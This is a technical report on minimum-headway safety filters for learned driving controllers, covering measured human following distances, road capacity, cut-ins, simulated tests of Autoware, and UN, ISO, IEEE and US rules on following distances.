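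The tests of the headway filter cover at most about three hours. By the rule used earlier for simulations, three hours without a crash is compatible with a true rate of up to one crash per hour. The measured gaps make such a high rate implausible in similar traffic, but they provide little evidence about events that happen once in thousands of hours.

A stationary queue on a fast road is one such event, and the first filter's settings were poorly suited to it. At 30 m/s, these settings require braking from 360 m, as calculated earlier, but the radar's range was only 250 m. When the stationary car came into range, the filter would immediately command braking at 5.5 m/s². Braking this hard could surprise the driver behind, and a much gentler stop is possible from that distance.

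Human drivers also made the tests safer than the automation alone would have been. In the four-car test, they had instructions to switch the controller off if they had any doubt about it. That was the right precaution, but it can remove the most dangerous moments from the data. If a driver takes over when another car swerves in, nobody learns how close the automated car would have come to hitting it.

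*ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), a road test by the American motoring organisation AAA, found that commercial driver-assistance systems often needed the driver to intervene in heavy traffic. AAA recommended that manufacturers improve how the systems respond, especially to cut-ins. A cut-in suddenly shortens the distance to the vehicle ahead, a problem these systems share with headway filters around learned controllers, although they are not such filters themselves.

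None of the tested controllers changed lanes by itself. Lichtlé and colleagues ruled out automated lane changes to limit the risk, and the cars in the hundred-car trial automated only speed and following distance. The road tests therefore include other drivers' lane changes, but not the harder case where the ego vehicle changes lanes and must judge the gap to a car approaching from behind.

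## What observed traffic shows about headways, cut-ins and road capacity

On German motorways, drivers following another vehicle spend more than half of that time less than two seconds behind it. A car with a two-second override therefore has to leave more room than most of the traffic around it. The larger gap takes up road space, and engineers often say it also invites other drivers to cut in. The extra space is easy to calculate, but field evidence on cut-ins is scarce.

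### How closely people follow

*Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (Leungbootnak, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares headways in five public recordings of traffic. It uses one value per second and leaves out headways below 0.5 s or above 25 s. In the two German motorway recordings, the most common headway was only about 0.9 s. The medians and shares in the table come from the best-fitting curve for each recording.

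| Recording | Roads | Median headway | Share below 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| highD | German motorways | 1.7 s | 58% |
| exiD | German motorway entries and exits | 1.8 s | 54% |
| NGSIM | Interstate 80, California | 2.5 s | 29% |
| Waymo | US motorways and city streets | 3.1 s | 21% |
| Lyft | a fixed city route in the US | 4.7 s | under 1% |

Low speeds explain part of the difference between motorways and cities, because the same distance between cars is a longer time headway in slow traffic. The Waymo and Lyft recordings also include automated cars, which may account for some of the longest headways.

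An older analysis of the same Californian motorway found much shorter headways. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used 1,341 stretches of car-following, each longer than 15 s, from one afternoon in April 2005. The most common headway was near 1.3 s, and 73% were below 2 s according to the fitted curve. The two analyses disagree by about one second, possibly because they treated the leading car's length differently. In a traffic jam at 5 m/s, measuring from front bumper to front bumper includes the length of the leading car, which adds one second if the car is 5 m long.

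Zhu and colleagues also used the fitted curve to train a learned controller, with the highest reward for headways near the human peak. The controller learned to keep a headway between one and two seconds. A two-second override would have braked it almost all the time, even though its time to collision fell below 5 s in 8% of cases, compared with 35% for the human drivers.

Time gaps measured from bumper to bumper on a Paris expressway confirm that very short headways are common. In *Experimental study of short range interactions in vehicular traffic*, Appert-Rolland (2009) used detectors in the road to time about 445,000 vehicles between 11 a.m. and 4 p.m. on weekdays. In the right lane, 15% of vehicles were less than a second behind the one ahead. In the faster left lane, the share was 21.5%, and 4.2% were less than half a second behind, a gap of less than 15 m at the lane's average speed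 of 110 km/h.

Shares like these depend heavily on which vehicles and hours a study counts. *Investigating speed-safety association* also used road detectors, but calculated the share over whole days and all vehicles, including those with no vehicle close ahead. On average, only 20% of vehicles had a headway below two seconds.

### Whether short headways lead to crashes

According to *Investigating speed-safety association*, earlier research found tailgating to be the main predictor of crashes between vehicles, especially rear-end crashes. This is plausible because a driver who follows more closely has less time to react. But the effect is hard to isolate by comparing roads or days. Heavy traffic shortens headways and also gives each driver more vehicles to collide with, so tailgating and crashes would rise together even if headway made no difference.

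A short headway is also a poor sign that a crash is about to happen, because crashes are rare. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* gives Michigan's rate as three crashes per million miles, or one every 540,000 km. Drivers cover much of that distance less than two seconds behind another vehicle. Even if tailgating multiplied the risk by ten, nearly every short headway would still end without a crash.

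*Vehicle Following Distance Violation Detection with City Surveillance Cameras* cites Vogel's distinction between a short headway, which marks a potentially dangerous situation, and a short time to collision, which marks a conflict that is already developing. An override that brakes for every short headway therefore acts mostly on situations that would have resolved without it. That may be worth doing for a learned controller nobody fully trusts, but the number of interventions is a poor measure of how many crashes the override prevents.

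Several short headways in a row are worse than one. If a driver reacts late and has to brake harder than the car ahead, the next driver has even less room. Appert-Rolland found long lines of vehicles linked in this way. The speeds of two cars with six others between them were still strongly correlated (a coefficient of up to 0.6) when the whole line passed in six or seven seconds. An automated car with a longer headway would break up such a line, but measurements of its own safety would not include this benefit.

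### Drivers who want to overtake

Some short headways last only a moment, because drivers close up on a slower vehicle just before they pull out. *Empirical study of lane-changing behavior on three Chinese freeways* found that headways below one second were two to three times as common among vehicles that changed lanes as among all vehicles.

Appert-Rolland tested whether drivers preparing to overtake could explain all the short headways in the right lane. If so, a driver less than half a second behind a leader should usually have a free space to the left. She measured the time from each such vehicle to the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in the left lane, and compared the results with those for randomly chosen moments. The close followers were more likely than chance to have a left-lane vehicle beside them or just ahead or behind. Many therefore could not overtake at once, and their short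 headways probably lasted until the left lane cleared.

An override would brake in both situations. When a driver or controller is about to pull out, braking disrupts a manoeuvre that is safe if the next lane is free, as in the earlier example of the truck. When the car is stuck behind a slow vehicle and cannot change lanes, a longer gap has almost no drawback, since the car cannot go any faster. A filter that measures only the headway to the leader cannot distinguish these two cases.

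### What a longer headway costs the road

A vehicle in a steady line occupies its headway plus the time it takes to cover its own length and the gap it would leave at a standstill. The number of vehicles a lane can carry per hour is therefore

flow = 3600/(T + L/v)

where T is the headway in seconds, v is the speed, and L is the length plus standstill gap, here 7 m.

| Headway | Flow at 10 m/s | Flow at 20 m/s | Flow at 30 m/s |
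|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2,100 | 2,700 | 2,900 |
| 1.5 s | 1,600 | 1,900 | 2,100 |
| 2 s | 1,300 | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| 3 s | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

At 30 m/s, lengthening the time gap between vehicles from one second to two reduces the flow by 45%. Driving faster hardly increases the flow when time gaps are long, because the distance between vehicles, which grows with speed, already takes up most of the road.

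This is the largest loss to expect, since it assumes that every driver would otherwise keep one second. If all drivers kept 1.7 s, the median in the German motorway recording, the lane would carry about 1,860 vehicles an hour, and changing to two seconds would reduce that by 13%. The loss also depends on how many cars have the override. If one car in ten keeps two seconds and the rest keep one, the lane carries 2,700 vehicles an hour, 7.5% fewer than if every car kept one second.

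Two-second headways don't reduce traffic flow on a road with spare capacity. The right lane in Paris carried an average of about 1,160 vehicles an hour, although at its average speed of 25 m/s there was room for nearly 1,600 with two-second headways. Yet 15% of its drivers were less than a second behind the vehicle ahead, because they had bunched up behind slower vehicles. In about a third of cases, the line had formed behind a truck.

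Short headways also increase flow less than the formula predicts when traffic is unsteady. El-Baklish, Kouvelas and Makridis (2024), in *A Variable Time Gap Feedback Policy for String Stable Adaptive Cruise Control*, describe test-track experiments with lines of cars under cruise control. In steady driving, flow was highest at the shortest gap setting. When the leader's speed varied, flow at that setting fell to roughly that of the medium setting, because each car amplified the speed changes of the car ahead.

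El-Baklish and colleagues propose a variable headway. Their simulated cruise controller keeps one second in steady traffic and adds to it when the leader's speed changes. In a line of five cars, this prevented the disturbance from growing and nearly doubled the first follower's shortest time to collision. The design is reasonable for a target headway, but it doesn't establish how long the minimum should be. A car in steady traffic would be at one second when the leader began to brake, so the scheme would work only with a two-second override switched off.

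### Software that keeps eight seconds

A collision-free record in car-following can mean little if the controller keeps very long gaps, as the driving software Autoware.Universe, discussed earlier, does. The October 2026 assessment *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* tested it behind a simulated leader that started from rest, held a steady speed and then stopped, with 40 variations run three times each. Autoware never hit the leader, but its shortest headway at steady speed was between 5.5 and 9.4 s in every run, on roads where it drove at up to 8.3 m/s (30 km/h).

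The assessment classifies headways of 0.9 to 2.2 s as normal and those above 3 s as ultra-conservative. If every car kept Autoware's median headway of 8.5 s, a lane at this speed would carry fewer than 400 vehicles an hour, compared with about 1,270 at 2 s.

The software also avoided a collision in all 108 cut-in runs. It braked at an average of about 2 m/s² in each run, although the braking needed to avoid contact ranged from 0.1 to 4.9 m/s². In most runs it braked harder than necessary. In the most demanding run it braked at less than half of what was needed, which left a gap only a fifth as long as at the start.

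Autoware was cautious in some of the other tests too. At a crosswalk, it usually waited several seconds after a pedestrian had left its path before driving on. But it failed eight of the fourteen tests. When an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane, it collided in 71% of runs and never steered aside. On longer simulated trips, it crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The testers gave the software the exact positions of all other road users, so sensor errors cannot explain these results. A long headway protects against running into the leader, but most of Autoware's crashes in these tests were of other kinds or involved vehicles that had not been its leader.

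### Whether longer gaps draw more cut-ins

El-Baklish and colleagues repeat the common claim that long headways attract more cut-ins, but they take it from an earlier paper and offer no measurements. To test it, researchers would need to count cut-ins per kilometre at different headways in otherwise similar traffic.

The closest field data come from *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026). The paper examines 25,906 recordings of about nine seconds each, made by Waymo's automated cars, and reports 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars nearby. It suggests that the automated car's longer following gap gives others fewer opportunities to cut in, whereas the usual claim is that a longer gap gives them more.

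The counts support neither view. Each recording has one Waymo car but may have many human-driven cars within the 75 m searched. If there were nine per recording on average, drivers cut in on the Waymo car twice as often as on each human-driven car. The search also excluded vehicles that entered more than 25 m ahead, which leaves out more than half of the 60 m gap that a two-second headway gives at 30 m/s.

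In the Chinese motorway study, traffic at the fastest site averaged 26 m/s. The vehicle that ended up behind the lane changer there had a median headway of 2.8 s before the lane change and 1.2 s afterwards. Lane changers at this site were evidently using long gaps, but showing that they preferred long gaps would require knowing which gaps they passed up.

Ordinary traffic could even hide a real tendency for drivers to cut into longer gaps. Gaps are longest when the road is quiet, which is also when few drivers have a reason to change lanes. A simple comparison might therefore find fewer cut-ins into long gaps, even if every driver who changes lanes picks the longest gap available. A better experiment would be to drive the same car along the same road many times, with a randomly chosen headway setting for each trip, and count the vehicles that cut in. This would not be difficult, because commercial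 cruise control already has the necessary settings.

If the claim is true, cut-ins delay the ego vehicle only slightly. At 30 m/s, a car that cuts in and keeps two seconds behind the old leader sets the ego vehicle back by about 2.2 s. One cut-in every two minutes, roughly the rate of short starting headways in the first Nashville filter test, would delay it by just over a minute per hour.

The braking matters more. After the typical lane change at the Chinese site, a two-second filter with k = 0.1 would be 22 m short of its minimum gap. Behind a car that entered at the same speed, it would brake at about 1.1 m/s². This is gentle, but it would affect the car behind after every ordinary lane change.

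### How people drive near automated cars

Drivers may also treat an automated car differently because they expect it to give way. Alhuraish and colleagues found that drivers cut in closer to Waymo's cars than to human-driven ones, with median gaps of 7.6 m and 9.6 m. Judging by the median speeds, these gaps correspond to headways of very roughly 0.6 s and 1 s. The difference remained among cars travelling at 40–65 km/h. Cut-ins with gaps under 5 m, however, were rarer ahead of the Waymo cars (9% against 14%).

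They interpret the larger speed difference in front of Waymo's cars as a faster approach, and hence as a sign that drivers expect the automated car to yield. Their data suggest a less alarming interpretation, because in 91% of these cut-ins the entering vehicle was at least as fast as the Waymo car, so the gap was steady or growing. A filter that accounts for closing speed would often need to do very little, as in the earlier example of an entrant at 35 m/s.

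The median of the smallest distance during the manoeuvre is 12.1 m, which is larger than the median gap at entry. The smallest distance in a manoeuvre cannot exceed the distance at any one moment, so the two figures probably use different reference points on the vehicles. The comparison between the two groups may still hold, but 7.6 m is not a firm basis for a safety limit.

The recordings also cannot show why drivers cut in closer. Drivers may be exploiting the car's caution or trusting its brakes, or they may not have noticed that it was automated. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the Waymo car's longer following gap could create the space for close cut-ins, but they still recommend that automated cars leave at least 2 m more when vehicles are alongside. If the longer gap is part of the cause, that advice could encourage the close cut-ins it is meant to offset.

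Waymo's recordings may also be unreliable. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared them with independent observations of cars setting off at traffic lights in Phoenix. The automated cars in those observations followed at about two seconds, shorter than any value in Waymo's data. This discrepancy is a reason to check the data, but the Phoenix sample contained no more than ten such cases, too few to justify rejecting them.

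An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers decide how many automated vehicles are on the road. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), people drove in a simulator with different shares of automated trucks. With more of these trucks, the share of following time that drivers spent at short gaps fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. Part of this change may reflect which vehicles they were behind rather than greater caution in general, since the study recommends modelling the effect through drivers' choices of whether to follow an automated truck and how closely. Lasting differences between drivers were larger than any effect of the experiment.

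Crash records are one check on whether people's behaviour near automated cars does harm. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same areas and years, using crashes serious enough to report to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars, and they hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often. If drivers take more risks around these cars, the added risk has not been large enough to outweigh whatever makes the cars safer.

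Following distance may be one of those things, but constant attention, quick reactions and smooth braking may be too, and the crash rates don't show how much each contributes. To measure the effect of headway, a company would have to run the same software with different minimum headways, over enough distance for rear-end crashes to occur.

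## What traffic law and vehicle regulations require

Rule-makers have had to set following distances without such an experiment. The fines for human drivers that researchers cite start when the headway drops below about one second, at any speed. For automated cars, UN rules combine a headway that rises with speed, braking formulas for cut-ins and lane changes, and a duty to avoid certain collisions. The UN's newest rules, from 2026, mostly require a safe result and leave the method to the manufacturer.

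### Recommended and punishable headways

Zhu and colleagues report, citing earlier research, that Germany recommends a headway of 1.8 s but fines drivers only below 0.9 s, and that Swedish police use 1 s as their threshold for fines. The recommended German gap in metres is half the speed in km/h, so at 100 km/h it is 50 m, and a driver risks a fine below 25 m. For the United States, Zhu and colleagues cite only driver-training programmes, which teach that following safely is difficult at headways under two seconds.

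A fine for headways below 1.8 s would be hard to enforce. The median headway in the German motorway recordings was 1.7 s, so more than half of the drivers following another vehicle would be liable.

Braking distances give less support to 0.9 s. At 30 m/s, a 0.9 s headway is a gap of 27 m, which is enough if both cars brake equally well and the follower reacts within 0.9 s. In the earlier example with unequal brakes, even an automated car that reacts in half a second needs 34 m. The threshold therefore identifies driving bad enough to punish, but a driver who keeps a slightly longer headway is not necessarily safe.

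### A headway that rises with speed

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without the driver's input on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h and also permits lane changes.

The regulation prescribes a minimum headway for each speed up to 60 km/h. The table compares some of these values with the two-second rule.

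| Speed | Cars and vans | Buses and heavier lorries | *Two-second rule* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 km/h | 1.0 s (2.0 m) | 1.2 s (2.4 m) | *4.0 m* |
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s (6.7 m) | 1.6 s (8.9 m) | *11.1 m* |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s (15.6 m) | 2.0 s (22.2 m) | *22.2 m* |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s (26.7 m) | 2.4 s (40.0 m) | *33.3 m* |

From 10 km/h upwards, the headway for cars is one second plus a hundredth of a second for every km/h. With v in m/s, the minimum gap in metres is

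gap = v + 0.036·v²

This gap has the same form as a braking-distance margin for two vehicles at equal speed. A follower that reacts in one second and brakes at 5 m/s² would need almost exactly this gap behind a leader that brakes at 7.8 m/s². The regulation gives no derivation, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. In a 2021 meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects UN documents on vehicle rules, South Korea's expert traced the time gaps to traffic rules instead. Still, a headway that rises with speed fits unequal braking better than a constant one.

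Above 60 km/h, the regulation sets no headway of its own and requires the car to keep the minimum following distance of the country it is in. In Germany, if that minimum is the threshold for fines, the required gap falls from 26.7 m to 15 m as the car accelerates past 60 km/h. If it is the recommended distance, the gap rises to 30 m.

Manufacturers therefore have to find out what each country's law requires. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) summarises a July 2026 proposal from associations of carmakers and suppliers. The proposal would require manufacturers to document how a system used in several countries identifies the local traffic rules, and to provide information on testing in each territory. The responsible UN working party has approved an amended version.

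The car must also avoid hitting the vehicle ahead if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can, unless it has just cut in too close. And the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which the system operates. This second requirement covers the main weakness of headway, which is that the minimum following distance can be shorter than the distance needed to stop. At 60 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 31 m to stop, about 5 m more than the minimum following distance, so it has to start braking for a stationary car before it reaches that minimum.

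### Cut-ins and time to collision

Regulation 157 has a separate test for cut-ins, in which the entering vehicle is slower than the automated car and holds its speed. The automated car must avoid a collision if, when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking, the time to collision exceeds

closing speed/(2 × 6) + 0.35 s

The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 s before that moment.

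The time-to-collision test is equivalent to a braking-distance test. Multiplying both sides by the closing speed gives the gap a car needs if it reacts in 0.35 s and then brakes at 6 m/s². The threshold rises with closing speed, which avoids the problem with a fixed limit on time to collision.

| Closing speed | Time to collision must exceed | Gap | Headway at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.8 s | 3.8 m | 0.1 s |
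| 10 m/s | 1.2 s | 11.8 m | 0.4 s |
| 20 m/s | 2.0 s | 40 m | 1.3 s |

The earlier cut-in example, in which a vehicle at 20 m/s appears 12 m ahead of a car at 30 m/s, is just within the range the test covers. A car that took half a second to react would hit the other vehicle and fail. To pass, the car must react within about 0.37 s or start responding while the other vehicle is still moving towards the car's lane.

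After a harmless cut-in, the car may temporarily be below its minimum following distance. The regulation requires the car to restore that distance at the next opportunity "without any harsh braking", unless it needs an emergency manoeuvre. It also requires manufacturers to address the problem of each car in a line braking harder than the one ahead. The minimum following distance is therefore one the car returns to, as it was in practice in the Nashville tests.

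### The lane-change formula

For lane changes, rule-makers wrote a formula that combines a headway with closing speed. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) applies it to systems that change lanes after the driver switches on the indicator. The car must not start to cross the line if a vehicle approaching from behind in the target lane is closer than

gap = (v_r − v)·0.4 + (v_r − v)²/(2 × 3) + v·1.0

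where v_r is the approaching vehicle's speed and v the ego vehicle's. The formula assumes that the other driver begins to brake 0.4 s after the ego vehicle starts to cross, and brakes at 3 m/s². Once the speeds match, one second of headway must remain.

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 25 m/s and the approaching car at 36 m/s. The closing speed is 11 m/s, so the approaching car gains 4.4 m before it brakes and 20.2 m while it brakes. A final headway of one second at 25 m/s adds 25 m, for a total of 49.6 m. A final headway of two seconds would raise the total to 75 m.

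Regulation 157 uses the same formula with values that depend on the circumstances. The car must allow a reaction time of 0.4 s if it has detected the full width of the approaching vehicle for at least a second while moving towards the line, and 1.4 s otherwise. The requirements are looser for a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to safety after a failure or when the driver does not take over.

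| Case, with the speeds above | Assumed reaction | Assumed braking | Final headway | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lane change, approaching car seen for long enough | 0.4 s | 3.0 m/s² | 1.0 s | 50 m |
| Ordinary lane change, otherwise | 1.4 s | 3.0 m/s² | 1.0 s | 61 m |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre towards a slower lane, with ample warning | none | 3.7 m/s² | 0.5 s | 29 m |

The required gap more than doubles from the last row to the one above it, although the traffic is identical. The rule allows a smaller margin for the driver behind when a car has to leave the road, because that car needs a chance to do so.

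Regulation 79 also caps the approaching car's speed at 130 km/h in the calculation. If that car is travelling at 45 m/s (162 km/h), the formula still gives 50 m, half the distance it would give without the cap. Its driver would then have to brake at 4.8 m/s² or more to avoid contact.

Regulation 157 has no such cap for a vehicle the car has detected. If the car detects no vehicle behind, it must assume that one is just beyond its sensor range, travelling 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. A car travelling at 25 m/s on a road with a 130 km/h limit must therefore be able to detect vehicles about 96 m behind it. Regulation 79 requires a rear range of at least 55 m. The UN later tightened Regulation 157 with a supplement that, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), restricts ordinary lane changes to roads where the car can assess and handle an approaching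 vehicle's speed.

A fixed formula can be too strict for dense traffic. In a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Germany argued that the Regulation 79 formula doesn't account for how vehicles move during the manoeuvre and so requires gaps that are rare in some traffic. It proposed letting manufacturers supply their own formula if they kept to the same safety principle. The site marks the proposal as superseded, but later UN rules for driver assistance took a broadly similar approach. UN Regulation 171, published on EUR-Lex, sets general, technology-neutral provisions for assistance systems that go beyond the limits of Regulation 79.

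### What the industry standards add

ISO 15622, the standard for adaptive cruise control, gives headways of 0.8 to 2.2 s. These are target settings for a car whose driver remains responsible for braking, so they do not provide a threshold for overriding a learned controller. At the lowest setting, a car at 30 m/s follows at 24 m, closer than the 27 m below which German fines begin.

IEEE 2846 lists assumptions, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake, but does not set their values. It also does not prescribe a headway or an outcome.

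Those values make a large difference to the required distance. In *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, a set of Intel and Mobileye slides, Weast calculates the average braking of each of six vehicles from published stopping distances. The results range from 8.2 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.6 m/s² for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3. At 30 m/s, an ego vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of 35 m behind the Civic and 54 m behind the Porsche. The longer gap is a headway of 1.8 s, the same as under the "half the speedometer" rule.

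Weast proposes the RSS formula to regulators as a benchmark for any automated car, whatever technology it uses. But regulators would first have to decide whether every car should keep enough distance to allow for a leader that can brake as hard as a Porsche. Regulation 157 leaves the same question open, since it requires the car to avoid hitting a leader that brakes at full strength but does not specify how strong the leader's brakes are.

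### From distances to outcomes

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require the system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety-management system, monitor their cars after sale, and submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley (2026) contrasts this approach with a single performance threshold.

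GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* records a co-chair of the group that drafted the ADS regulations as saying that they rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. The regulations still allow tests, and cars must comply with national traffic law, including any limit on following distance. The EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, similarly combines tests with documentation. Manufacturers must show that their system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios.

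The standard of a "competent and careful" driver does not directly specify a following distance. Draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* asks manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard, and does not treat any one approach as better. One manufacturer could use measured headways and another a braking formula. A manufacturer that copied typical German motorway drivers would choose a headway of about 1.7 s, while one that followed the British Highway Code would choose at least 2 s.

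The UN rules exist both as a global technical regulation, which each participating country considers for its own law, and as UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Under a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object to Regulation 185, so it will not enter into force before the end of January 2027. It will fail if more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect within about a month.

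Work on the details continues at a UN group's meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. The agenda, posted on GlobalAutoRegs, includes how to assess a competent and careful driver. It also includes end-to-end systems, in which a learned model produces driving commands more or less directly from sensor data.

### The American search for objective tests

The United States took part in writing the global regulation but doesn't have to adopt it. In January 2026 the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, asked for comments, including on possible conflicts with American standards (*Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). A country that decides not to adopt such a regulation only has to notify the UN forum and give its reasons.

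NHTSA is also planning performance rules. The federal rulemaking agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, lists a request for comment on "behavioral competencies", the driving skills an automated car would have to demonstrate. The tests are to be objective, practicable and repeatable. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, and hopes to finish before the end of the current presidential term.

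That timetable looks ambitious. The rule has not reached the proposal stage, and Sidley doubts, in *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), that the current administration will complete it. In June NHTSA withdrew a separate plan for a national programme to evaluate automated vehicles. Most of its other work adapts existing equipment standards to cars without drivers. An October proposal, covered by Carter (2026) in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, also concerns equipment.

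So far, the American plan prescribes neither a headway nor a formula, though a test of following or cut-ins could eventually include one. Most of the incidents that prompted the plan involved neither following nor cut-ins. A minimum headway would not have prevented the incidents that Claims Journal mentions, in which Waymo cars drove through construction zones at speed or failed to stop for school buses, and self-driving cars from unnamed companies got in the way of emergency crews.

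### A number or a result

| Rule | What it prescribes |
|---|---|
| German and Swedish fines | a headway: 0.9 s and 1 s |
| UN Regulation 157, following | a headway that rises to 1.6 s for cars at 60 km/h, then national law |
| UN Regulation 157, cut-ins | a formula for when the car must avoid a collision |
| UN Regulations 79 and 157, lane changes | a formula with a headway and a closing-speed term |
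| ISO 15622 | a range of target headways |
| IEEE 2846 | assumptions to consider, without values |
| UN global rules of 2026 | an outcome, with a safety case as evidence |
| US performance rule | undecided |

The best reason to put a minimum headway into law is that an outsider can check it. Police can measure it from the roadside, a court can understand it, and a regulator can test a learned controller against it without examining its neural network. A safety case, by contrast, requires an authority with the skill and time to challenge the manufacturer's evidence. Serious crashes are also too rare for a short trial to show whether the car is as safe as a competent driver.

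But a car can comply with a headway rule and still drive badly. The Autoware software's median headway of 8.5 s would satisfy every minimum in the table, yet the software crashed far more often than human drivers in simulated trips. An outcome rule can cover crashes that a headway rule doesn't prevent. The draft UN regulation also forbids unreasonable disruption to traffic, which could apply to such long gaps, though according to the guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, other drivers may still have to slow down in normal interactions.

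Regulation 157 has the most convincing combination of rules. Its table gives inspectors a headway value to check during steady following, and its other requirements cover stationary vehicles, hard braking and cut-ins, where headway alone is a poor guide. It is weakest at motorway speed, where the headway value depends on national laws written for human drivers.

An engineer should be careful about copying any of these numbers into a safety filter, which acts at every instant and can command as much braking as its formula requires. A fine punishes a driver after the event, and the headway that triggers it does not have to leave enough room to brake. The minimum in Regulation 157 applies to the whole driving system, and the car may fall below it temporarily.

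The choice of filter constant shows how the two can conflict. Suppose a filter enforces the rising headway of Regulation 157 with

h = gap − v − 0.036·v²

If another car enters the lane 12 m ahead when both cars are travelling at 60 km/h, h is −14.7 m. The derivation used for a constant headway gives an acceleration cap of k·h/(1 + 0.072·v), which here is k·h/2.2. With k = 0.1 per second, the filter brakes at a gentle 0.7 m/s². With k = 0.5, it brakes at 3.3 m/s², although the cars are not getting closer. The regulation does not define harsh braking, but the driver behind might well consider 3.3 m/s² harsh.

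A manufacturer can avoid the conflict by including the legal distance, plus a margin, in the learned controller's target. The override can then use a lower threshold based on the car's brakes, sensors and closing speed, so it need not brake hard for every harmless breach of the legal minimum.
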